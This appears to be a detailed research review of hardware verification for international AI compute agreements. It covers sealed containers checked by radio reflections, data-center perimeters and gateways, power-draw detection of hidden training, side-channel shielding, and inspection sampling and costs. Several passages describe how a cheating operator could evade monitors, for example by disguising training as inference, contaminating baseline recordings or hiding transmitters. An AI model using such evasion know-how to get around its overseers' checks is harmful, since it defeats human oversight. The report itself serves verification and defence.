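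Like the radio sensors for small casings, the method relies on reflections. The researchers put empty steel drums in a six-meter steel container, along with two antennas and 20 small aluminum mirrors. Motors could turn each mirror to 200 positions. Before leaving, the verifier tries many random combinations of mirror positions and keeps a secret list of the resulting signals. Later, the verifier sends the owner one of these combinations. The owner has to set the mirrors to it, measure the signal and return the result quickly. If the result matches the list, the container's interior is very probably unchanged.

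The method could detect one drum moving by about a millimeter, and moving it by 7.5 millimeters had as much effect as removing it. The signals stayed stable enough to compare over four weeks. The verifier didn't have to trust the measuring equipment, because the owner could not fake a result without knowing the correct one.

The owner could try to learn the right answers in advance. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that the mirrors have at least 10^18 distinguishable combinations. Measuring them all at 0.4 seconds each would take about 13 billion years. A neural network could learn to predict the signals from far fewer measurements. Networks trained on about a million examples failed with 16 to 20 mirrors, but the researchers estimate that 11 million would be enough for 20 mirrors. Collecting that many would take about eight weeks.

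That is too short for a container meant to stay away for years, but adding mirrors helps. Going from 12 mirrors to 16 nearly quadrupled the estimated number of examples needed, to 3 million. If that trend continued, 40 mirrors would provide more than eight years of protection, although better learning methods could shorten this considerably.

The verifier would also have to repeat the test about once a minute, so that the owner had no time to change something and put it back. A year of tests would use about 526,000 combinations, which would take two and a half days to record at the joint facility. The verifier could record fewer if it mixed in combinations that weren't on its list, because the owner couldn't tell the difference.

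A bigger problem is that the test container stood still indoors and held no running machines. Tobisch and colleagues suggest that the parties could prepare a container in one place and install it wherever the owner chose, but did not test this. A rough road could easily shift something by a millimeter and make the secret list useless. The verifier would then have to record a new list at the destination, which would reveal the location.

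Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested radio monitoring on a running server for ten days while its workload and temperature changed. A robot repeatedly inserted a one-millimeter needle at 117 places, and the system detected it at 114 to 116 of them without any false alarms. With radio parts that cost less than $5, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. The radio waves reached all 117 places well, but coverage was weaker near the walls. Staat and colleagues did not test the vibration and shocks of transport, and they say that any loss of power must count as a possible break-in.

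Moving parts caused more trouble in a later experiment, which used a much narrower range of radio frequencies. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, found that switching on a fan in a desktop computer caused false alarms in 83 percent of measurements. When they made the system insensitive enough to prevent false alarms, it missed 77 percent of the needles. They then added a panel with adjustable radio reflections and tuned it to reduce the fan's effect. This cut the misses to 23 percent, still without false alarms.

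The panel can also protect against an attacker who sends a radio signal to cancel out the traces of a break-in. If the panel's settings are secret and keep changing, the attacker doesn't know which signal to send. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues have not yet combined the panel with remote tests like those of Tobisch and colleagues.

A container full of AI chips would have pumps, flowing coolant and probably many fans. But a person who entered it or replaced a server would cause a much larger change in the radio signal than a needle would. Radio monitoring therefore seems more promising for detecting that kind of intrusion than for detecting a thin probe.

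### Inference in hidden containers, training at known sites

Harack and colleagues suggest a way to reduce how much the verifier must check at secret locations. If both states believe the balance of power depends mainly on developing AI, and much less on running it, they could limit hidden containers to inference and do all major training in large data centers at known locations. Harack and colleagues note that states have generally been more willing to accept limits on what they build in peacetime than detailed rules on how they use their weapons.

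This split could also make war less likely. A state that started to leave the agreement would put its training sites at risk, because its rival would know where they were. But the rival could not expect to destroy all of the state's hidden inference capacity, so it would gain less from striking first.

Sealed containers are better suited to inference than to training, because training needs more repairs. But that alone would not stop a determined owner from using them for training. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The containers would therefore need strict limits on how much data they could exchange. Even then, a single container, like any pod of four racks, could do a lot of training by itself.

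The split also depends on inference having little effect on AI development. The verifier would need to know whether the hidden models were generating training data or helping to design their successors, and armed forces would probably be least willing to provide that evidence.

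## Enclosing a whole data center

Inspectors can visit a large data center at a known address, unlike a hidden container, and the verifier can treat the whole building as one enclosure. At the imaginary site, a single boundary would replace 1,389 boundaries around racks, but nobody would record the traffic among the 100,000 chips inside.

### Checking the building and watching its doors

A secret room full of chips would defeat the whole arrangement, so inspectors have to start with the building. Together, the proposals of Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart give roughly this procedure:

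1. The owner declares the design of the site, including its rooms, cooling pipes, power lines and network cables. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building, preferably during construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at nuclear sites.
2. Inspectors check a random sample of the chips against a register and confirm that the machines are connected as declared.
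3. People and goods pass only through a few entrances, where cameras and staff watch for undeclared equipment coming in and chips going out.
4. Cameras and other sensors inside the building watch for tampering.
5. All data to and from the outside world goes through gateways that both sides have verified.
6. Inspectors return when the owner wants to change or replace equipment, when the verifier suspects a violation, and at random times in between.

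Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busy at first and to visit only occasionally afterward. An existing site needs more work than a new one because nobody monitored its construction, so inspectors may have to examine all of it.

Data centers already have security cameras, but the verifier cannot rely on cameras that the owner controls. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, which uses tamper-evident cameras that its inspectors check on site. The owner could take apart a random sample of the verifier's devices to look for spying equipment.

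The sensors could include infrared cameras, microphones, radar and vibration detectors. They would show that someone was opening a rack, but not what its chips were computing. Harack and colleagues think that such monitoring, if done correctly, would not affect the owner's security. But they also warn that sound, heat and power use can reveal secrets, so the readings would have to be kept coarse or confidential.

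### Four digital perimeters

Once the walls and doors are secure, the verifier has to control the data that crosses the boundary. Harack and colleagues describe four ways to do this. All four assume that the hardware inside has no other means of communication and that nobody can bring in more.

| Perimeter | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The site has no outside connection, and couriers carry encrypted files in and out | Hidden signals and staff can still carry data, and remote monitoring is difficult |
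| Verification of all traffic | Gateways fingerprint everything that enters or leaves | The fingerprints don't reveal what the data means |
| Enforced encryption | Gateways lock all outgoing data with one key from each side | Ordinary users can't read the answers unless both sides help to unlock them |
| Verification and encryption together | Gateways fingerprint the traffic and lock it | The system is more complicated, and hidden meanings remain possible |

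An air gap could suit a site that only trains models, since a finished model can be carried out on a disk, but it doesn't suit a site that runs a chatbot. The verifier's cameras and sensors also cannot send data out without breaking the gap. Inspectors could stay on site and read the devices there, but Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify such a facility.

Verifying all traffic is more practical for a site with customers. The gateways work like the taps at the edge of a rack. If the racks also have their own taps, a cheater would have to defeat at least two devices with separate secret keys. But an operator could still hide data inside legitimate traffic, as it could at the edge of a rack.

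Enforced encryption works best for finished models on their way to a test, as in the two-key scheme for pods. It doesn't show what the site computed, so the verifier needs a second source of evidence. Fingerprints provide one, and the encryption still protects any copy that the recording equipment misses. But Harack and colleagues caution that complex combinations of cryptographic systems can fail in new ways.

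### What power, heat and traffic totals show

A few ordinary electricity meters can measure the consumption of an entire data center, which makes them good at exposing crude lies. If the operator of the imaginary site declared 10,000 chips idle but ran them at full speed, the site would draw several megawatts more than if they were idle.

Working out how many operations the chips performed is much harder. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software. A meter for the whole building also counts what the cooling, the network and the ordinary processors consume, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract.

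They propose a method called compute accounting, in which the verifier checks that the declared work explains nearly all the computing that took place. In one version, meters show how many hours the chips were active, and the verifier calculates how many of those hours the declared work needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

Suppose the imaginary site's H100s were all active for 30 days, a total of 72 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10^26 operations. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If the verifier assumes 40 percent efficiency, the declared run would take about 69 million chip-hours, close enough to the total to raise no suspicion. But if the operator's engineers had secretly reached 50 percent, the run needed only 56 million. The difference of about 14 million chip-hours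 would be enough for a hidden run of 2.5×10^25 operations, well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

The verifier could assume 50 percent to be safe, but an honest operator that reached only 40 percent would then be unable to account for about 16 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. They think methods based on outside sensors best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* instead calculates a conservative upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power record allows, without considering what kind of work the chips did.

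The readings are also worthless if some of the power bypasses the meter. Inspectors have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and they can compare the power readings with the heat leaving the building, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2,400 liters per second, and a hidden 5-megawatt supply would raise that by 5 percent. Heat measurements can't distinguish a forbidden model from a permitted one that uses the same amount of power.

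Traffic totals reveal even less at this size. They could expose a site that was training a model jointly with another site, but not one that did all its training on site. The theft of a model could also go unnoticed. At full capacity, the site's requests and answers would come to about 16 gigabits per second, or 173 terabytes a day, so sending out an 810-gigabyte model would add less than half a percent to one day's total.

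### Recognizing training by its power draw

Experiments in 2026 suggest that power readings can show what kind of work a single chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 ten million times per second. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even detailed power readings from inside a data center could not reliably identify the chips' work, a judgment that now looks dated, at least for single chips.

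*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. The improved detector caught at least 99 percent of the training in three cases, although it had not been prepared for the disguise under test. In the fourth case, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, but a further test for each weight update raised it to at least 98 percent.

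A cheaper method uses measurements that chips already report, such as their power and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested this method on a collection that included 59 disguised workloads. The method identified training with about 98 percent accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87 percent for the hardest disguises. The verifier would also have to trust that the prover's chips report accurate measurements.

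Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and flagged everything that looked different, instead of teaching a program what training looks like. On one H200 running a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The same rate on each of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence to establish the true rate, but a large site would need a rate far lower than this.

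The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem.

Putting a sensor on every chip loses much of the simplicity of a single large enclosure. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore studies what a verifier could learn from one power meter for the whole building. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips all compute at the same time and then exchange their results, which takes less power than computing. The building's power use rises and falls with this cycle, about once a second, whereas inference has no such steady rhythm.

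The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators didn't try to hide. The meter had to take at least two readings per second, a low rate that should also reassure the owner. Harack and colleagues warn that 1,000 readings per second from a single GPU can reveal the data it is processing, while combined readings from many chips don't pose the same danger.

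Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level so that 1 percent of five-minute periods without a large training run would trigger it, or about three false alarms a day. They tested eight ways to hide the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked well. It hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. But over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs, with a false alarm for one run in 1,000. In small training experiments, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

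These results make a building-level power meter look worthwhile, especially for a rule that allows only inference. But they come from simulated power readings, and no one has yet confirmed them at a real data center. Other workloads with a similar power pattern could trigger a false alarm, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could hide the signal by smoothing the power draw. If a rule permits some training, the meter cannot distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one.

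### Suppressing hidden signals

Gateways are useful only if data cannot leave by another route, such as radio waves, sound, power cables or cooling water. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a defense that engineers could add to existing sites. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The design assumes the prover is a state that may have hidden transmitters in its own servers.

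It also assumes that this state wants to appear compliant and will cheat only where it is unlikely to be caught. This helps the verifier, because the cheater loses if it is caught once, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender can lose everything through one mistake. The site must also have guards, fences and cameras to protect the defenses.

The other important assumption is that the verifier can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would take more than three years to leak out. Allowing leaks this small makes the defense far cheaper than trying to stop every signal.

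The maximum speed of any hidden channel depends on its range of frequencies and on how strong the signal is compared with the background noise:

maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal ÷ noise)

The verifier can therefore weaken the signal, add noise, or do both. Limiting a radio channel with a bandwidth of one gigahertz to one kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

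MIRI proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with more metal between the racks. Cables, air and water enter through passages with at least two right-angle bends. Inside the enclosure, a jammer produces radio noise that the prover cannot predict. The verifier's sensors have the noise pattern and can subtract it, or they can take readings during brief pauses in the noise, so the jamming doesn't hide a secret transmitter from them.

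Other parts of the design deal with signals that travel through solid objects and liquids:

- Filters and added noise suppress signals in the power cables.
- Air gaps and vibration-absorbing supports stop sound from passing between racks through the floor.
- The cooling water falls through air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and makes hidden cables visible.
- Devices at the boundary convert light from the optical fibers into electrical signals and back again, so that none of the prover's original light leaves the enclosure.
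- A tempered glass plate under each rack shatters if anyone drills up from below.

Inspectors would then make unannounced visits to look for equipment with no legitimate purpose in a server, such as sound transmitters or unusually sensitive antennas. They could examine most enclosures from the outside, open or X-ray a smaller number of servers, and take a few apart completely.

MIRI estimates that the materials for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' $32 million cost. For the whole hypothetical site, that comes to roughly $6 million to $26 million. Guards and inspections are extra and could easily cost more than the materials. Taking apart a random sample of ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware. If 1 percent of the site's racks contained hidden equipment, that sample would have less than a 10 percent chance of including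 one of them.

The physics behind the design is well established, but the complete system is a proposal based on three weeks of research. Nobody has built a prototype, and MIRI recommends that governments build one and try to defeat it before they rely on the design. MIRI is also unsure how much the power filters would cost and whether even a complete teardown would find the best-hidden equipment.

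The tolerated leaks also add up across a site, just as leaks hidden in ordinary answers do. The imaginary site would have 174 groups of eight racks. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second and nothing stopped the signals at the outer walls, together they could release the 70-billion-weight model in about a week. The verifier should therefore set a limit for the whole site as well as for each group. Even one group's allowance would be enough to carry hidden requests and answers. However, regular memory wipes, which MIRI also suggests, would make it harder to keep a hidden model there.

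### Where the records are examined

The audit computers that compare the gateways' fingerprints with the original records can be at the data center or elsewhere. Their location matters because the records may contain the owner's most valuable secrets, and the verifier may want to keep some of its tests secret.

An audit cluster at the data center would be a small group of computers in a secure room with no outside connection. The records would never have to leave the site, which helps because Cankaya and colleagues estimate the output at 1,260 petabytes a year, far too much to send elsewhere in full. Baker and colleagues expect that getting both sides to trust these computers would be harder than getting them to trust a simple recording device, because the sides would have to disclose and inspect much more complicated chips.

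For a separate cluster, they suggest dividing responsibility for security. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers, so that the prover couldn't rig the results. The prover would control the surrounding room, block outside connections and search people as they left, so that only the agreed results got out. The same division could probably work at the data center itself if the owner let the verifier run a room there.

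Harack and colleagues prefer a data center in a neutral country, which both sides would inspect and monitor. Nothing could enter or leave without both sides' agreement. Each side could review the other's programs before they ran, and confidential computing would hide the programs' data. Having several such centers in different countries would prevent one host government from demanding concessions by threatening a shutdown.

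If an automated check couldn't settle a dispute, human experts might examine the records inside the center. For each question, they would report only whether the prover had complied. But the experts would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues suggest that they might have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases, they might have to live in isolation.

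A neutral center that held the secrets of two rival states would be a very attractive target. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data center was believed to be secure against serious attacks by a capable state. They suggest that each side could keep the power to wipe or destroy the center's memory in an emergency. The neutral center looks better for disputes and especially sensitive tests, while an audit cluster at the data center seems more practical for routine checks of large amounts of data.

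### The chips that nobody examines

A perimeter around the building provides very little evidence about individual chips. Suppose the operator secretly used 1,000 of the imaginary site's 100,000 chips for training. Those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 290 days without sending anything through the gateways. They would use about 1 percent of the site's power, which could easily fall within the margin of error of compute accounting.

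The building-level power meter would probably miss it too. Kimpson and colleagues designed their simulations to find one large run, and their examples of ordinary activity included small training runs that each used just over 1 percent of the computing power. Harack and colleagues conclude that a digital perimeter considerably limits secret uses but cannot rule out every plausible way of cheating.

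Some of this weakness is easier to accept if guards protect the whole site. *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, an online post about sealed GPUs, discusses keeping them in something like a military base. An attacker could still break in and defeat the seals, but might need months to make use of the chips. The seals would only have to slow the attacker down. Engineers could design boxes that technicians can open for repairs, and wouldn't have to find every flaw in advance.

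The post acknowledges that someone must then notice the break-in and serious consequences must follow. Cameras can be hacked, so the site might also need spot checks. The post argues that noticing a break-in is still much easier than preventing one, which seems right. But its title refers to a data center "you control", and under a treaty the prover normally controls the building. The argument therefore applies best to a shared site, or to one where the verifier has its own guards and cameras.

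If a data center is well guarded, cheap seals can be enough to keep taps and cables in place. But the owner can train a forbidden model without opening any boxes, because its staff can start the program from an ordinary keyboard. The verifier therefore still needs the data from the taps.

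## Repairs, inspections, money and time at each size

A seal is useful only while it stays closed, but the hardware inside it keeps breaking. According to Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. This suggests that roughly 1.3 percent of the chips failed in 54 days, or about 9 percent in a year.

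Some of those chips may have worked again after a restart, so fewer than 9 percent may have needed replacing. But cables, network cards and other parts failed too. Meta attributed about 78 percent of its 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is 13 or 14 hardware interruptions a year for every 100 chips.

At 9 percent, the imaginary site loses about 25 chips a day, or one an hour. If chips fail independently, the chance that a sealed unit of n chips has at least one failure within a year is:

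chance of a failure = 1 − 0.91^n

This gives a 9 percent chance of a failure within a year for one chip, 53 percent for an eight-chip server and 99.9 percent for a rack of 72. A rack loses a chip about every eight weeks, and a container of four racks loses one about every two weeks. Newer machines may be more reliable, but even if only 3 percent of chips failed each year, a rack would have an 89 percent chance of a failure. Real failures also cluster, for instance when coolant leaks or a batch of chips is bad, so some racks would have fewer failures and others more.

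### Discarding, waiting and repairing

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever reopen a sealed enclosure. This is realistic for a single chip, because a failed chip is useless anyway and its replacement could arrive in its own sealed casing. Eight-chip servers are already too large to throw away after a failure, because the site would discard about 6,600 of them in the first year, along with some 46,000 working chips. Racks would last eight weeks on average before being discarded.

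A rack could instead carry spare chips inside the seal, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. A 72-chip rack has about a 97 percent chance of losing no more than 11 chips in a year. An operator that always needed 61 working chips could seal the rack for a year with some confidence, but would have to buy 18 percent more chips than it needed. If the software can use every chip that still works, less capacity is lost, because an average of only about 4.6 percent of the chips would be dead over the year.

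Petrie and Aarne point out that whether spares help depends on the network. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the chips connect through central switches, so the others can work around a failed chip. Google's TPUs pass data from neighbor to neighbor in a grid, so one failed chip disrupts the routes.

The verifier also has to confirm that chips reported as failed have really failed. If one in ten of a year's 9,000 failure reports were false, the operator would gain 900 secret chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in about 11 months. Harack and colleagues suggest that a pod's hardware might be able to prove that a failed chip is switched off, with power readings and other measurements as a cross-check. Lost contact alone is poor evidence that a chip has failed, and they warn that AI chips break too often for it to be a reliable sign of tampering.

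Operators will often want to replace a broken part quickly. Harack and colleagues propose having an inspector watch such repairs, but they say that someone still needs to study how much this would slow operators down. By a rough estimate, the inspectors would cost little compared with the hardware. If each repair takes two hours and each side sends one inspector, the site would need about 21 full-time inspectors to cover 25 repairs a day. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $4 million a year. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack, the site's racks would cost about $5.6 billion, so the yearly cost of inspectors would be less than 0.1 percent of the cost of the racks.

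The lost computing time costs more. After each repair, the verifier may want to wipe the whole rack's memory, which could take a day if the trays contain large disks. If every repair stopped a rack for a day, 25 racks would be out of action at any time, and 1,800 chips would sit idle so that 25 could be replaced.

The operator can reduce this by letting a few dead chips accumulate before opening a rack. The figures below assume that each opening stops the rack for a day and that the rack otherwise keeps running on its working chips.

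| When the operator opens a rack | Openings per day at the site | Dead chips awaiting replacement | Chips idle during openings | Total chips out of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 25 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| After the second failure | 12 | 700 | 900 | 1,600 |
| After the fourth failure | 6 | 2,100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Once a year | 4 | 4,600 | 300 | 4,900 |

Waiting for the second failure is slightly better than repairing at once, and waiting a year is much worse than either. If a repair and wipe took only three hours, immediate repair would be clearly best, with about 220 chips out of use. This is a strong reason to keep big disks, which are slow to wipe, out of the trays. Repairs also idle fewer chips when enclosures are smaller. Stopping each broken eight-chip server for a day would idle only about 200 chips, provided that inspectors could wipe one server without its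 neighbors holding its data in the meantime.

Sealing whole containers would put the most chips out of use. If the owner recalled each container once a year and the trip and inspection took two weeks, it would be away 3.8 percent of the time. Including chips that died between visits, about 8,400 of the 100,000 chips would be out of use.

When the boundary surrounds the whole data center, technicians can repair racks without opening it. But about 25 new chips come in and 25 old ones go out every day, and guards have to check them at the doors. They compare the new chips with the register and make sure the old ones are broken. Otherwise, the operator could label working chips as scrapped and send about 9,000 a year to a secret site.

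### How many units to inspect

Repairs bring inspectors only to the racks that the operator reports, so a cheater would avoid reporting a rack it had tampered with. At an honest site, though, only one or two of the 1,389 racks would go a year without losing a chip, so a group of 14 that never needed a repair would look suspicious. The cheater might realize this, so the verifier also has to choose some units to inspect at random.

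Suppose the cheater has compromised 1,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, each chip has its own enclosure, and an inspector always recognizes a compromised one. The first chip the inspector picks is clean with probability 99,000/100,000. If it is, 98,999 clean chips remain among the other 99,999, and so on. With N units, of which K are compromised, the chance that n inspections find nothing is:

P(miss) = (N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

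This drops below 5 percent at 298 inspections. The simpler formula in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes an unlimited number of units and gives 299. The two results differ more when the sample is a large share of all the units. If the same 1,000 chips sit in 14 racks, the exact formula gives 267 racks to inspect and the simpler one gives about 296.

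As a rule of thumb, the number of randomly chosen units inspectors must check to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one compromised unit is about 3 divided by the share that are compromised. If 1 percent are compromised, that is about 300 units, whatever their size. The rule no longer holds when the sample would be a large share of the site's units.

| Sealed unit | Compromised units | Inspections for 95% confidence | Chips inside the inspected units |
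|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1,000 of 100,000 | 298 | 298 |
| Server | 125 of 12,500 | 295 | 2,360 |
| Rack | 14 of 1,389 | 267 | about 19,200 |
| Container | 4 of 348 | 183 | about 52,700 |
| Data center | 1 of 5 | 5 | 500,000 |

The last row covers a hypothetical case of five sites like this one, with tampering at only one. If inspectors visited four, they would have just an 80 percent chance of including that site, so they have to visit all five.

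How much the last column matters depends on what inspectors do with each unit. If they only check seals, checking 267 racks is no more work than checking 298 chips. If they have to examine the chips, they could pick 298 at random from the whole site and open the roughly 268 racks that contain them, without examining all 72 chips in each rack. Most of the expense would then come from breaking and renewing the seals. But this would catch only altered chips, and could miss an extra cable or a transmitter elsewhere in the rack.

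More thorough inspections cost more. MIRI proposes outside checks in which an inspector switches on a radio jammer inside an enclosure and measures how much signal leaks out. Opening a server causes downtime but can reveal an undeclared hard drive, which an operator might use to preserve data during a memory wipe. X-rays can show whether a component differs from a known good one, a method already used to detect counterfeit electronics.

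If inspection destroys the hardware, the cost depends heavily on the size of the unit. At MIRI's price, each chip accounts for about $56,000 of its rack's cost. Destroying 298 chips and their share of the surrounding equipment would therefore cost about $17 million, compared with about $1.1 billion for 267 racks, nearly a fifth of the site. MIRI also suggests destroying only selected parts, since some of the best hiding places are in components that are cheap to replace.

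### When the sampling figures fail

All of these numbers hold only if inspectors never overlook tampering, which is an optimistic assumption when the cheater is a state. If inspectors recognize only half of the compromised units they examine, they need to examine about 600 single chips instead of 298, or about 530 racks instead of 267, which is inconvenient but feasible.

Checking all 348 containers would still leave a 6 percent chance of missing all four compromised ones. Visiting all five data centers would give only a 50 percent chance of success, and returning to a site may not help if the inspectors lack the means to find what is hidden there. A large enclosure needs much better inspectors because the verifier has so few chances to catch a mistake.

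The figures also depend on how much cheating would matter. If 100 secret chips were enough to worry the verifier, it would have to inspect about 2,950 single chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The same 100 chips would fit into two racks, and inspectors would have to visit 1,079 of the 1,389 racks for the same chance of picking at least one of those two. The cheater can also choose how to spread its chips, and it would do best to concentrate its tampering in as few enclosures as possible. If it put one compromised chip in each of 1,000 racks, three random inspections would probably expose it.

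Finally, the operator must not be able to predict which units inspectors will sample or hide evidence of tampering before they arrive. With a week's notice, it could replace a compromised rack with a clean one. Cameras and guards at the doors make such a swap harder, so random inspections work best alongside them.

A verifier may not need 95 percent confidence to deter cheating. In *A system overview*, Cankaya cites a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state's loss from getting caught would be ten times its expected gain, a detection chance just above 10 percent should deter it. Eleven random inspections of chips or racks would provide that. But a state that believed secret AI training would give it a decisive military advantage might accept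 a much higher chance of detection, and it is hard to see how the verifier would know. Tampering missed in one round can still be found in the next, so regular small inspections seem better than one large one.

### What the equipment may cost

Cankaya expects politicians and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He adds in *A system overview* that far higher costs would be sensible if they prevented a catastrophe. Petrie and Aarne make a similar rough guess that the tolerable cost is ordinarily 1 to 2 percent, rising to 5 percent if regulations require verification and 20 percent if senior leaders strongly support it.

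For the imaginary site, 1 percent is about $56 million. That is about $560 per chip, $4,400 per server or $40,000 per rack, depending on what each enclosure holds. Building a single-chip casing with its sensors, any battery and a guarantee processor for $560 looks very difficult. At 10 percent, the budget would be $5,600 per chip, which seems more plausible for a device made in large numbers.

Building the protection into the chip might be cheaper still. Ansari describes a proposal for small circuits that track a usage allowance and stop the chip when it runs out. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand copies would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. The copies would be scattered across the chip, and an attacker would have to disable them all. But a chipmaker would have to design them in.

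Sealing at the rack level seems to fit the budget more easily. MIRI estimates that the materials for its shielding would cost $4,400 to $19,000 per rack, less than 1 percent of the hardware cost, when eight racks share an enclosure. It notes that enclosing each rack separately would cost more. Cankaya's earlier estimates add 0.3 to 0.5 percent for taps on the storage network, and storing a year of records would add roughly 0.4 percent. The total is about 0.8 to 1.4 percent, close to the ideal ceiling and far below the upper one.

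The estimate leaves out guards, inspections and the computers that check the records. It also covers only inference. A pod that only runs models needs just a few devices at its boundary to resend optical signals. If several pods train a model together, MIRI estimates that each needs hundreds of these devices, costing up to several percent of the servers' price. Enclosing the whole training cluster avoids much of that expense, because the fast links stay inside the enclosure.

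Slower computing can easily cost more than all of this equipment. Losing 1 percent of the site's capacity wastes another $56 million, the equivalent of buying 1,000 chips and never switching them on. Nvidia's confidential computing reduced output by about 4 percent in the company's own tests, and encrypting NVLink traffic around single chips might use 3 percent of their capacity. The best repair schedule for racks loses 1.6 percent of capacity if each opening takes a day. A design that meets Cankaya's 1 percent target on paper can therefore cost the operator several times as much in practice.

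### Guards and small sites

Guards are a large part of the cost of a data-center boundary. Keeping one post occupied around the clock takes about five people. If each side keeps one guard at each of a site's four entrances, the site needs about 40 guards, who cost $8 million a year at $200,000 per person. That is about 0.14 percent of the value of the imaginary site's racks. Cankaya expects that seals alone will not be enough, and if so, smaller enclosures don't remove this expense.

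At smaller sites, the same guards cost much more relative to the hardware. Scher and Thiergart warn that a verifier may have to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips, since a state could combine several of them for a secret training run. A site of that size has about $280 million of racks, and 40 guards would cost nearly 3 percent of that every year. The computers that check the records might take up as little as three racks, according to *A system overview*. At MIRI's price, three racks would add 0.2 percent to the cost of the imaginary site but more than 4 percent to the cost of the small one.

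A boundary around the building is therefore cheap per chip only when the building is large. A state that spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites would need 20 sets of guards, perhaps 800 people in all. It could save money by sending the records to a shared checking facility, but then it would have to let its secrets leave its own buildings. Sealed racks cost about the same wherever they are, so they look more attractive for scattered hardware.

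### Retrofits and the wait for new chips

Chip counts and cameras are the quickest measures to introduce because they need no new technology. At least for a rule about where chips are, this favors using the data center as the unit, and also the rack if it has ordinary seals.

Equipment that records computation takes longer. Cankaya's *A system overview* requires a design that can be installed within weeks or months using parts that manufacturers already produce, but several parts are not ready. For example, power-line filters of the necessary quality are mostly handmade in small numbers. MIRI suggests that in an emergency, engineers could first block the fastest hidden channels that need no special hardware and add other defenses as production increases. Once the equipment exists, a crew fitting ten racks a day would finish the imaginary site in about 20 weeks.

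Casings for chips and servers are further from ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers who took on the work could design and test one version of a guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the open research problems in July 2025, and TamperSec was still developing its products in 2026.

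The slowest route is to wait for chips with the necessary hardware built in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts, and if one started now, it would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

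That estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, the old chips would make up a larger share for longer. In either case, the old chips would still exist at the end of the period, and a patient cheater could use them.

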